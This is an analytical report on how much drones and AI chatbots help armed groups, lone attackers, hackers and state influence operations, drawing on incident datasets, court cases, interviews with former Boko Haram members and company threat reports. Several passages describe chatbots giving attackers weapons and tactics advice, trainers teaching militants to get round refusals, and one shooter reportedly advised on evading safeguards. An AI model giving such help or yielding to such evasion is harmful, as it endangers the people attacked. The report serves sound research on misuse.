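Global data on drone strikes are a poor guide to how deadly armed groups' drones are. Palestine accounts for 2.6 percent of drone strike events since 2018 but 22 percent of the deaths, or about eight times the average number of deaths per event. Ukraine has about a third of the average. Armies launched most of those strikes. Three other datasets cover only non-state attackers.

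DSG, a company that has compiled terrorism data for the US government, counts the Houthis' attacks. The figures for Mexico come from *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised its main results.

| Attacks counted | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed groups worldwide, 2006–2023, where the death toll is known (Haugstvedt) | 623 | 494 | 0.79 |
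| The same, without the two deadliest attacks | 621 | 294 | 0.47 |
| All of Haugstvedt's attacks, if those with no known toll killed nobody | 1,122 | 494 | 0.44 |
| Houthis (DSG) | 326 | 249 | 0.76 |
| Mexican cartels and other criminal groups, 2021–2025 (Doctor and colleagues) | 221 | 77 | 0.35 |

The two deadliest attacks, which used missiles as well as drones, hit a military compound in Yemen in 2020 and a military college in Syria in 2023. Together they killed at least 200 people, about 40 percent of all the deaths Haugstvedt recorded. Without these two attacks, the average falls below one death for every two attacks, or to about one for every four if attacks with no known toll killed nobody.

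Most drone attacks kill no one. In Mexico, only 27 of the 221 attacks caused deaths. Seldon's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* describes a comparison that also found that terrorists' drone attacks were deadlier than cartels', though cartels hit civilian targets more often. Better aircraft may explain part of the difference in deadliness, since Iranian-backed groups have military-grade drones.

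These rates measure harm, but measuring outcome uplift requires a comparison with what the group would have done without drones. ISWAP's 92 attacks in 2025 killed 384 people, or about four per attack, several times the rate for drones in any row of the table. The comparison is loose because it sets mass assaults on bases beside single small bombs and draws on different databases. A drone attack also puts the group's fighters at far less risk, since they stay out of range and can try again the next day. Drones may therefore contribute mainly by enabling attacks that would not otherwise have happened and by providing the scouting that makes ground assaults deadlier. None of these datasets measures either effect.

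### How the counts go wrong

Counts of drone attacks vary widely by source, and the differences can change conclusions about where armed groups use drones. Haugstvedt found 22 attacks in Mexico up to 2023, because he included only those whose date, place and target he could verify. His later study of cartels used 44 incidents from 2017 to 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026). Mexico's defence ministry had counted 605 by 2023. If the ministry's number replaced Haugstvedt's 22 in his worldwide data, the share of attacks in the Middle East and North Africa would fall from 91 percent to about 60 percent.

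ACLED merges all strikes by the same attacker in the same place on the same day into one event, which lowers the number of recorded attacks and raises the recorded deaths per attack (ACLED 2026). In March 2024, for example, a Mexican cartel dropped more than 40 explosives on several towns over 72 hours. If it hit four towns on each of three days, ACLED would record about 12 events.

ACLED usually records a ground assault supported by drones as a battle, not a drone strike. A search for drone strikes therefore misses many of the operations in which drones may matter most, such as ISWAP's combined attacks on bases. It also misses many failed attacks, because ACLED puts interceptions in another category. Haugstvedt includes interceptions, but nobody can count the drones that crashed before reaching their targets.

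Part of any rise in recorded attacks may also come from increased reporting, because once drones are news, reporters ask about them and villagers learn to recognise the sound. In Colombia, however, two separate counts rose steeply, so the growth there is very likely real. ACLED recorded 1 attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 0, 61 and 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). But ACLED's total fell from 62 percent of the ministry's in 2024 to 45 percent in 2025. This could be because ACLED merged several attacks into one event, or because newspapers lost interest as attacks became routine.

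Most of the data do not reliably separate shop-bought quadcopters from military drones, which is their worst fault for a study of consumer technology. ACLED notes the type of drone only when its sources mention it. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 percent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data, many of them with aircraft that hobbyists could not buy. Excluding those groups leaves about 517 attacks, half of them by the Islamic State. But this division is crude because it excludes Hamas's consumer drones along with the Houthis' long-range ones. An open database, *Targeted Small Drone Attacks on Civilians*, labels drones by size and marks uncertain cases, but it covers only attacks on civilians, and its compilers warn that it is incomplete.

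### Did adoption reach a plateau?

Drone attacks by armed groups have clearly increased since 2024. In addition to the rise in Colombia, insurgents in Africa carried out nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times the number for 2024, according to ADF Magazine. This increase might seem to contradict Veilleux-Lepage and Rassler, who argued in the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* that terrorists' use of drones had been on a plateau since 2018.

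The plateau they described was in methods, though, and the number of users had been growing all along. The number of non-state groups with at least one drone attack rose from 6 in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. The two authors also expected the war in Ukraine to set off a new burst, so a rise after 2024 fits their prediction more than it refutes it.

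Attack totals cannot show whether this is the predicted burst, because that depends on how groups now attack. In the Sahel, for instance, JNIM attacks most often, but the FLA has changed its methods more.

Fewer groups may be starting to use drones each year, while existing users attack more. Of ACLED's 469 groups, 58 attacked with drones for the first time in 2025. The other 411 had already done so, an average of up to 103 new users a year from 2021 to 2024. The evidence is weak, because the 2025 figure dates from early December, late reports may add to it, and a militia that splits or changes its name can look like a new user. Myanmar's resistance alone consists of many separate units, and a dataset that lists them one by one would show many new users when they armed themselves and few afterwards.

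A better test of the plateau would track the share of each group's attacks that use FPV drones, fibre-optic control or several aircraft at once. A burst would appear as a rise in that share across many groups, even if total attacks stayed the same.

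## Criminal cases of lone attackers who used drones or chatbots

Datasets of armed groups leave out lone attackers. These people have no workshop, no instructor and no colleagues to catch their mistakes, so in principle they have the most to gain from a drone that nearly flies itself or a chatbot that answers technical questions. This is why much of the concern about AI uplift is about them. HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* analyses 923 attacks from 2010 to 2024, and its regional percentages imply that about 360 of them took place in Europe and North America.

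### Drone plots in countries at peace

In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate who wanted to fly model aircraft loaded with explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol. In November 2024 it arrested Skyler Philippi as he prepared to fly a drone carrying a bomb into an electricity substation in Nashville. Both men had relied on undercover FBI agents for their explosives. Such aircraft became far cheaper and easier to fly in the thirteen years between the arrests, but a lone plotter still had trouble getting a bomb.

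The table lists the main cases outside war zones from three surveys: *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a brief for Australia's Lowy Institute; *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026); and *From Propaganda to Practice* (Peterson, 2026). It also includes a more recent case from *5 accused in alleged drone and sniper plot* (Soisson, 2026). The table's last three entries are based on allegations by police and prosecutors.

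| Case | Plan | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2011 | Fly explosives into government buildings | Plotter had an aircraft | FBI sting |
| Caracas, 2018 | Kill President Maduro with two drones | Both drones exploded and injured soldiers | Drones missed their target |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | Apparently damage a power substation | Drone reached the area | Crash |
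| Birmingham, UK, 2023 | Build drones for the Islamic State | 3D-printed prototype | Arrest |
| Phoenix, 2024 | Bomb a Pride parade, then attack the crowd by drone | Planning | Arrest |
| Nashville, 2024 | Destroy a power substation | Drone and bomb near the target | FBI sting |
| Michigan, 2025 | Shoot people at a military base after scouting it by drone | Scouting flights | Arrest |
| Belgium, 2025 | Kill the prime minister | 3D printer and an unfinished bomb | Arrest |
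| Queensland, 2025 | Use a drone carrying a bomb | Explosives and a drone with a bomb attached | Arrest of seven people |
| Washington, 2026 | Attack politicians at a White House sports event with drones and a sniper | Not yet clear | Arrest of five people |

None of these plots killed anyone. The one that came closest, in Caracas, involved a group with links to military defectors, so it is weak evidence of what individuals can do. The Lowy Institute's brief attributes the Pennsylvania incident to far-right extremists, but US agencies had still not identified the pilot when they described it a year later. Two less ambitious flights succeeded, and neither hurt anyone. In 2015 a Japanese protester landed a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office. In a separate Pennsylvania case in 2019, a man dropped small explosives near his former girlfriend's home,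 according to prosecutors.

Lone attackers who used drones for scouting have killed more people than those who used them as weapons. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 had used a drone to film a target beforehand. The man who tried to assassinate Donald Trump at a Pennsylvania rally in July 2024, killing a spectator, flew a drone near the site a few hours before the shooting. Both men chose guns for the attack itself. Nobody has shown that either flight made the shooting deadlier, and both attackers could have learned much of the same information on foot.

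### Why so few attacks followed

In 2018 Stratfor's *When drones attack the threat remains limited* repeated the company's forecast that the world was "ripe for an attempted drone attack against a civilian target". Attempts did become more common, and the Lowy Institute reports a sharp increase in plots over five years. Its examples amount to only a few a year, though consumer drones sell in the millions.

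Explosives seem to be the main bottleneck. *Drone Threat 2025*, by the security consultancy TorchStone Global, argues that a drone is only as lethal as what it carries and that would-be bombers in the West have struggled to buy or make explosives. The Islamic State's pilots were supplied by munitions factories, while a person in Nashville or Phoenix had to look for a supplier and risked meeting an undercover agent with each approach to a stranger.

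A lone attacker also has easier options than a drone. Europol counted 45 completed, foiled and failed terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, and most involved lone actors or small cells using simple methods, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. A knife or a car needs no assembly, and even a working drone carries only a small load. A drone makes more sense against a target that a person cannot easily reach, such as a fenced substation or a guarded politician. About half of the cases in the table involve such targets.

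Lack of skill is harder to assess because police usually intervened before the plotters had to fly a drone. Peterson finds that recent plotters are less likely than earlier ones to have military or scientific training, and that Islamic State supporters have published increasingly detailed drone manuals. He also concludes that the manuals do not teach readers enough to carry out an attack. Dass puts more weight on the manuals and on how easy drones are to buy, but the British plotter was an engineering PhD student and one of the Belgian suspects was studying cybersecurity. The most technically able plotters may therefore still get furthest, even if more beginners now try.

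So far, lone attackers have fallen behind armed groups, as Kenney's theory, but not Cronin's, suggested. Most of these individuals ran out of materials or time before a teacher could have helped, so the lack of one was not the main reason they fell behind.

### Chatbots in four attacks

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the explosives and fuel inside it went off. The blast slightly injured seven bystanders. According to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding surveillance, and described the case as the first known in which the chatbot had helped someone build a bomb. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings.

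OpenAI has an interest in this answer, but it is plausible because a soldier with his training could probably have found what he needed with a search engine. The material police published does not show how much time the chatbot saved him or whether its answers changed the device.

The best-documented chats are from the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and injured six. The local television station WCTV obtained the accused man's messages from prosecutors, and the magazine Mother Jones (2026) summarised them. He had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. About three minutes before the first shots, he asked how to operate his gun, and ChatGPT told him. Any owner's manual explains this, but so close to the attack, a quick answer may have been worth more to him than a better one found later. The logs cannot show whether, without ChatGPT, he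 would have worked it out, looked it up or given up.

In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy in Finland stabbed three girls at his school, all of whom survived. Court documents describe hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months, including research on attack methods and on hiding evidence. A knife attack requires so little knowledge that the length of this research is better evidence of his preoccupation than of what he needed to learn.

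In the deadliest and most disputed case, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother, her half-brother, five pupils and a teacher in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account for gun violence in June 2025. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided the risk was not imminent enough and only banned the account. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

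Much of the rest is allegation. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a Mother Jones article claiming that ChatGPT discussed the effect of a gun in a classroom with the shooter and advised her on getting round its safeguards. The article did not disclose its sources. *ChatGPT Helped “Sadistic” School Shooter Build 3D-Printed Weapons* (Armed with Reason, 2026) reports a later article's claim that the chatbot helped her build weapons at home. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to want confirmation from the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said in February that they were reviewing her devices and online activity, but the public claims about the chats do not come from their findings.

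The lawsuits do not establish whether the chatbot gave the attacker uplift either. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that survivors and families have filed 37 lawsuits against OpenAI. They accuse the company of aiding the attack, but their main complaint is that it failed to warn the police. Some allege that managers overruled a safety team that wanted to do so. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision. A company could be at fault for staying silent even if its product had given the attacker no uplift. The attacker had also shown many other warning signs, including involuntary hospitalisation, and police had once taken guns from her home and later returned them.

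### Encouragement as well as information

An armed group gives its members approval and company as well as training. A lone attacker normally has to do without these, but a chatbot can provide approval and company much better than a search engine can. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. The chatbot did not need any knowledge of crossbows to play this role.

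Mother Jones interviewed five specialists who assess threats of violence. One said that technical answers give insecure people a feeling of power. Another, Andrea Ringrose, said that chatbots let people assemble plans in minutes that they "otherwise would have been incapable of assembling themselves". Ringrose sees such cases and directly claims uplift, but the evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot compare these people with similar ones who had only a search engine. Another specialist cautioned that individual cases do not prove that the technology alone causes violence.

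If chatbots mainly affect whether a person decides to act, an experiment that tests volunteers' knowledge will miss the effect.

### Counting plots that involved AI

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, report a "notable rise" in such use that year, based on their own database of plots and attacks. They found that attackers used AI to learn, to picture the planned attack and to refine their tactics through conversation. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America from the start of 2025 to October 2026.

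Eleven cases is a small number. Even if all of them had taken place in the European Union in 2025, they would equal less than a quarter of the 45 attacks Europol counted. Eleven is also a minimum, since investigators do not always look for chatbot conversations or publish what they find.

The rise is difficult to interpret because chatbot use was growing everywhere. If six in ten young men used a chatbot regularly and chatbots had no effect on violence, about six in ten young male attackers would still have chat histories. Some would have mentioned the attack in their chats, as earlier attackers did in their searches. A count of plots involving AI would rise with the number of users, even if the number and severity of attacks stayed the same.

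*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a 2026 article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, reviews recent cases and finds that the tools brought gains in efficiency but no new capabilities, partly because so much of the material was already online. An attack in New Orleans on the day of the Las Vegas explosion fits this view. A man inspired by the Islamic State drove a pickup truck into a crowd and killed 14 people. He had scouted the area with smart glasses, as Broekaert and Clarke note, but the truck caused most of the deaths. Livelsberger used a chatbot and had a more complicated plan, but he killed no one other than himself.

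### Comparing the two records

The chatbot users in the Florida and Tumbler Ridge shootings killed ten people with guns, so it is fairer to compare them with attackers who scouted by drone and then used guns. Those attackers killed 52 people in Christchurch and Pennsylvania. Chatbots look much more dangerous than drones if the shootings are compared instead with the plots listed above, in which drone-borne weapons killed nobody. In the deadly attacks of both kinds, the attackers used the new technology to help them attack with an older weapon, and nobody has shown that they could not have killed without it.

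A person who decides to attack with a drone has to obtain a bomb, attach it and practise, and may be caught at any of these steps. Asking a chatbot adds no such steps and can be part of any plan, including a knife attack. Chatbots should therefore appear in many more cases than drones, whether or not they make much difference to the results.

Both can also expose the user. Ferdaus and Philippi met undercover agents, and OpenAI can read most of what its users type. In Florida, a 25-year-old bank analyst described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems detected the messages, the company informed the authorities, and he later pleaded guilty, according to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the case. Van Rootselaar's second account shows that this monitoring can fail, and it doesn't cover open-weight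 models that people run on their own computers.

### What court records can show about uplift

Prosecutions overrepresent plotters who boasted online, trusted an undercover agent or kept their chats, so a list of foiled plots can make lone attackers look less competent than they are. When a plot ends in a sting, it is also impossible to know whether the suspect would ever have found real explosives.

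Selection bias does not explain the absence of deaths from drones, though, because a bomb dropped on a crowd in London or Chicago would make the news whether or not the police already knew of the pilot. The drone record is therefore more reliable on deaths than on how plotters prepare. Scouting flights are easier to miss, and there may have been many more than the record shows.

The sample of chatbot cases is skewed in both directions. A successful attacker who deleted the chats, or used a model that keeps no central record, may look like one who never used AI. If a model refuses to help someone and they give up, there is no case, which hides any benefit from safeguards. Meanwhile, journalists and lawyers now look for ChatGPT use in every mass shooting, so weak connections get attention too. Tsui and Riess (2026) reported in *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* that,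 according to Massachusetts officials, the accused teenager had used ChatGPT to write "fantasy stories" about killing family members. The stories may be evidence of intent, but they gave him no obvious new ability.

A logged chat proves that someone used a model, but not that the model helped them. To show uplift, investigators would need a dated record of a plotter who was stuck, asked the model, followed its answer and then got further. They would also need the plotter's search history, to see whether other sources had already failed. If the claims about homemade weapons in Tumbler Ridge are true, the police may be able to check this, because they have the attacker's devices and OpenAI has given them information about her accounts. Even if the records showed this sequence, a hobbyist forum might have given her the same answer a day later.

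## How organised groups use AI, from interviews and company reports

Outsiders see little of how organised groups use AI. A lone attacker's chat history shows what that person asked, but in a group one member may question the chatbot while others build and fight. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as new and unsophisticated. Its example was ISWAP, which used AI to edit videos and text. But people who had been inside the group said ISWAP had by then been asking chatbots about weapons and tactics for more than a year.

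### Twenty-seven former members

Their accounts come from Antonia Juelich's study *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-eastern Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram. Juelich uses the name Boko Haram for both factions, ISWAP and its rival JAS. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, most of whom had last been active in 2024.

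Juelich had worked on the conflict for almost a decade, but she told France 24 in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it still took a lot of trust-building before people would talk. Dexter Ingram, a former head of the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, says in *The Handler Was the App* that the evidence exists only because someone had helped these fighters leave.

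Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mainly to 2023 and 2024, but that appears to be the period the interviewees described. France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025. Juelich herself gives summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). Most interviewees were therefore describing chatbots from one to three years earlier, which were much weaker than today's. Only one could describe AI use in 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

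### What the group asked

Both factions capture much of their equipment from the army, so they often have weapons they do not know how to use. They used to ask contacts in the Islamic State's network and wait for a reply, or for a trainer to arrive. Juelich explains in a podcast (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*) that commanders now enter the weapon's model and serial number into a chatbot and ask how to maintain or repair it. This mainly saves time. It is one of the clearest claims of uplift in the study because the interviewees could compare the chatbot with what they had used before.

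They also asked about tactics, logistics and how to avoid detection, and used a chatbot to review attacks afterwards. One former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. Aum Shinrikyo was bad at reviewing its failures, so help with this could be valuable. But the group might have learned the same lesson from its losses without a chatbot.

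In the best-known example, the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases that stopped ISWAP's motorcycles. ISWAP members had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and asked a chatbot how to do it. Mechanics then upgraded the motorcycles, according to Ndagi in *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says*, and the riders rehearsed. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If those 26 were all the riders who tried, more than two in three died. The group got the codified knowledge from a chatbot but still had to acquire the tacit knowledge through practice, and few organisations would accept so many deaths to do so. A former member said that the riders could clear the trench at the next attack.

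Several interviewees said that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives. Others described people dying in experiments after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not tell whether the advice was wrong or the members had carried it out badly. One commander praised AI because "trial and error can kill you", but the group clearly still learned that way.

Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons. The group's leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons, but these seemed out of reach, and the group's use of AI remained conventional.

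### Trainers, specialist teams and paid accounts

Foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State visited ISWAP repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use chatbots. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across its territory. According to *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), the trainers demonstrated the software on a big screen, and a former commander told Juelich he first saw OpenAI's logo there. The trainers also supplied laptops, set up accounts and answered questions online afterwards. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts.

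ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that both factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. They picked trusted bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers for the teams, according to The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. The teams questioned several chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed paid accounts, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots and had to pass their questions up the hierarchy. Chatbot refusals did not reliably stop trained users.

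Much of this resembles the way armed groups built their drone programmes.

| Feature | Drone programmes | AI in the Boko Haram factions |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 13 Islamic State trainers sent to the Lake Chad basin in late 2024; Ukrainian instructors for the FLA in Mali | Repeated visits by Islamic State-linked trainers to ISWAP; other jihadist contacts for JAS |
| Specialist unit | The Islamic State's al-Bara' bin Malik Brigade; the FLA's drone team | AI teams of 5 to 20 people |
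| Outside procurement | Islamic State buyers in Denmark and Britain, with deliveries through Turkey | Laptops and paid accounts arranged with help from abroad |
| Continuing supplies | Aircraft, batteries, spare parts and munitions | Subscriptions, electricity and an internet connection |

The group needed trainers even though anyone can use the product by typing a question, partly because of the product's safeguards. The trainers also taught commanders how to deal with refusals, a need that a network could meet more easily than a lone attacker could. Leaders also wanted control. They did not trust their foot soldiers and already restricted phones and internet access.

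The new teams required little reorganisation. ISS Africa's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes the specialised units both factions already had, including a police service with its own leader and informants. Adoption-capacity theory would predict the factions' quick uptake of AI.

On the same podcast, Tricia Bacon, a terrorism researcher who had recently returned from Somalia, said that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, seemed to be behind the Nigerian groups in adopting AI. American air strikes have made it wary of phones and the internet. It is also learning drone skills from the Houthis, and members who trained in Yemen are now teaching others. Bacon thinks any organisation would struggle to take in two new technologies at once. Bacon acknowledges not knowing everything al-Shabaab does with AI, so some of the difference may come from who has talked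 to researchers. In Mali, researchers believe that JNIM has used AI to help modify its drones, according to DW.

### Drone and AI adoption in the same group

ISWAP took up AI much faster than drones. The Nigerian army first reported militants' drones in 2018, nearly six years after the Phantom quadcopter went on sale. The first documented armed drone strike came almost 12 years after the Phantom's release. Organised use of AI began in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release, when the foreign trainers started work, and ISWAP used chatbots for its operations throughout 2024.

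The gap is smaller than these dates suggest. ISWAP did not exist in 2013. It formed when Boko Haram split in 2016, and it was flying drones within two or three years. By the time chatbots appeared, it also belonged to an international network that could send instructors. Outsiders date ISWAP's drone use from sightings, while the dates for AI come from former members, who might also remember drone experiments from before 2018.

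Even so, some of the difference is probably real. Unlike drones, chatbots didn't need to be smuggled across the desert or replaced after a crash, and a commander could try one without risking an expensive aircraft.

The interviews are good evidence that ISWAP used AI regularly by 2024, but they do not establish that it fought better as a result. Outsiders can at least count drone attacks and look for damage, whereas a team can consult a chatbot every day without leaving anything for them to count, whether the advice is excellent or useless.

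Interviewees told Juelich that AI had played a crucial part in arming ISWAP's drones, giving the group specific answers after long experiments, internet searches and foreign help had not been enough. This would be an example of uplift at a bottleneck, but the timing makes it hard to confirm. The first documented strike came at the very end of 2024, around when the Islamic State's drone trainers arrived, and most of the interviewees had left by then. They may have been describing the preparations or earlier, unreported strikes. If AI did solve the technical problem, other limits must have remained, because ISWAP has still carried out few armed drone attacks.

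### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' capability, and she does not claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Some coverage goes further, such as an ASIS article that says the findings indicate an uplift in capabilities. Her interviewees described task uplift, such as faster weapon repairs, but the interviews did not measure outcome uplift. There was also no control group to separate the effect of AI from that of the trainers, manuals, search engines and years of combat experience the same people had.

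The interviews call for caution, partly because a former commander may not remember after a year or two which idea came from a chatbot and which from a trainer or a film. Someone who served in a select team also has reason to make it sound important, and someone who built bombs may prefer to give the chatbot part of the credit or blame. Selection also makes AI look more useful than it was, because people who had access to it and found it useful had the most to tell, and a group that tried chatbots and gave up would be unlikely to attract a study.

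Other features make the accounts more believable. Members of two rival factions described similar teams and similar restrictions. Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, so she had a chance to check details. A boastful witness would not invent the deaths in training, the wrong answers or the complaints about a shortage of technical expertise. The study is therefore strong evidence that both factions organised themselves to use AI, reasonable evidence that this saved them time, and weak evidence that it made them deadlier.

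The companies' records could settle some of this. Ingram notes that the study rests on field testimony, not server logs. A Google spokesman said the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse, according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but it is better placed than most to judge what its model would have said. A dated log together with an interviewee's account of the same problem would be much better evidence than either alone.

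AI companies also replied that their safeguards had improved since 2024. In November 2026, however, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators, as Juelich notes. The investigators did not carry out the plans, so this is evidence about access to advice, not about successful attacks.

Bacon guesses that AI makes some established groups 5 or 10 percent better at particular activities, and perhaps 20 percent at most. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects the effect to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Gains this small would be almost impossible to see from outside. If AI had made ISWAP's attacks 10 percent deadlier, it would account for about 35 of the 384 people the group killed in 2025, and a change in army tactics or a single large raid could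 easily hide that. Some benefits would not appear in death tolls. Interviewees said that AI had reduced the group's own casualties, which outsiders rarely know.

Juelich largely agrees that the gains so far are incremental, but she worries that they add up until a group can solve a problem it couldn't solve before. She also thinks analysts set the bar for a "new" capability too high. Bombing from drones was new to ISWAP in 2024, even though the technique was already old. Her point applies well to chemical weapons, which are also old but have been used by very few groups.

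### Hackers and fraudsters

ISWAP still needed mechanics, explosives and riders to use a chatbot's advice. A hacker or fraudster can often use the output on the same computer. If a lack of physical supplies was the main limit on armed groups, AI should make a larger and earlier difference to hacking and fraud.

OpenAI's June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes ten cases of misuse, including an online-work scam probably run from Cambodia, deceptive job applications and several covert influence attempts. By October, OpenAI was describing criminals and state-linked hackers who added AI to their existing tools rather than designing new operations around it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). Russian-speaking groups, for instance, tried to refine parts of their malware. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption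 report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities.

Gains in speed and volume were easier to find. Anvilogic, a security company, summarises the benefit to hackers as faster translation and faster work on routine code. Organised fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, used ChatGPT to contact more people, invent financial experts, translate group conversations and handle the internal logistics of their scam centres. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators used ChatGPT to write some messages and left others to an automated chatbot. Romance fraud is much older than AI, but it used to need a person to conduct every conversation.

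Anthropic's reports from the same period provide stronger evidence that small teams can do more. In August 2025 the company said that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of more than $500,000. Such extortion had usually required several specialists. In November it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The hackers got into only a few, and the model's output sometimes included supposedly valid passwords that did not work.

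These two cases go beyond the pattern OpenAI described in October 2025, and they suggest that AI had begun to replace skilled labour in hacking as well as speed it up. They are still a company's selected examples, and Anthropic did not compare the extortionist with a similar criminal who had only ordinary hacking software, so the size of the uplift is unknown. Even so, they differ greatly from ISWAP's use of AI, because a tool that can run commands on a computer carries out part of the attack itself, whereas a person who asks AI how to jump a trench still has to make the jump.

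### State-linked influence campaigns

Influence campaigns also need no munitions, and governments can pay for staff, which makes these campaigns a useful contrast with poorer groups. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Besides writing posts, the operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage replies on several platforms. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts, probably from Russia, that promoted a supposed think tank based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the operation falsely attributed research to real academics. Paganini (2026) points out in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that it used the familiar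 method of creating a credible-looking institution with plenty of content, without dramatic deepfakes.

OpenAI's October 2026 account describes a more successful Russian operation. Its operators ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for and produced much of its published research themselves. The operators did use ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

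OpenAI placed this operation in Category 5 of the six categories it uses to rate the reach of influence campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first operation at that level the company had disrupted. Yet the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. The campaign with the widest reach therefore seems to have owed much of that reach to hired people, false identities and planted stories. Its internal reports need the same caution as a former fighter's memories, because operators have a strong reason to tell their bosses that a story succeeded. The official denials are better evidence because they came from outside the operation.

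The Iranian operation depended more on volume. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles, roughly 14 each, which about a dozen outlets published or republished. One or two people with a chatbot could plausibly write that much, but so could a small office of fluent writers. Calculating the labour saved would require knowing how many people worked on the articles and for how long. AI also made the operation's social media comments easier to write, but they appeared to attract little attention.

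Small teams can therefore produce text, translations and code on a scale that once took more people, and at least one hacker seems to have done the work of a team alone. The influence cases do not show a similar change in results. Those operations seem to be limited by trust and attention, which the Russian operators tried to gain by employing real researchers.

### What company reports miss

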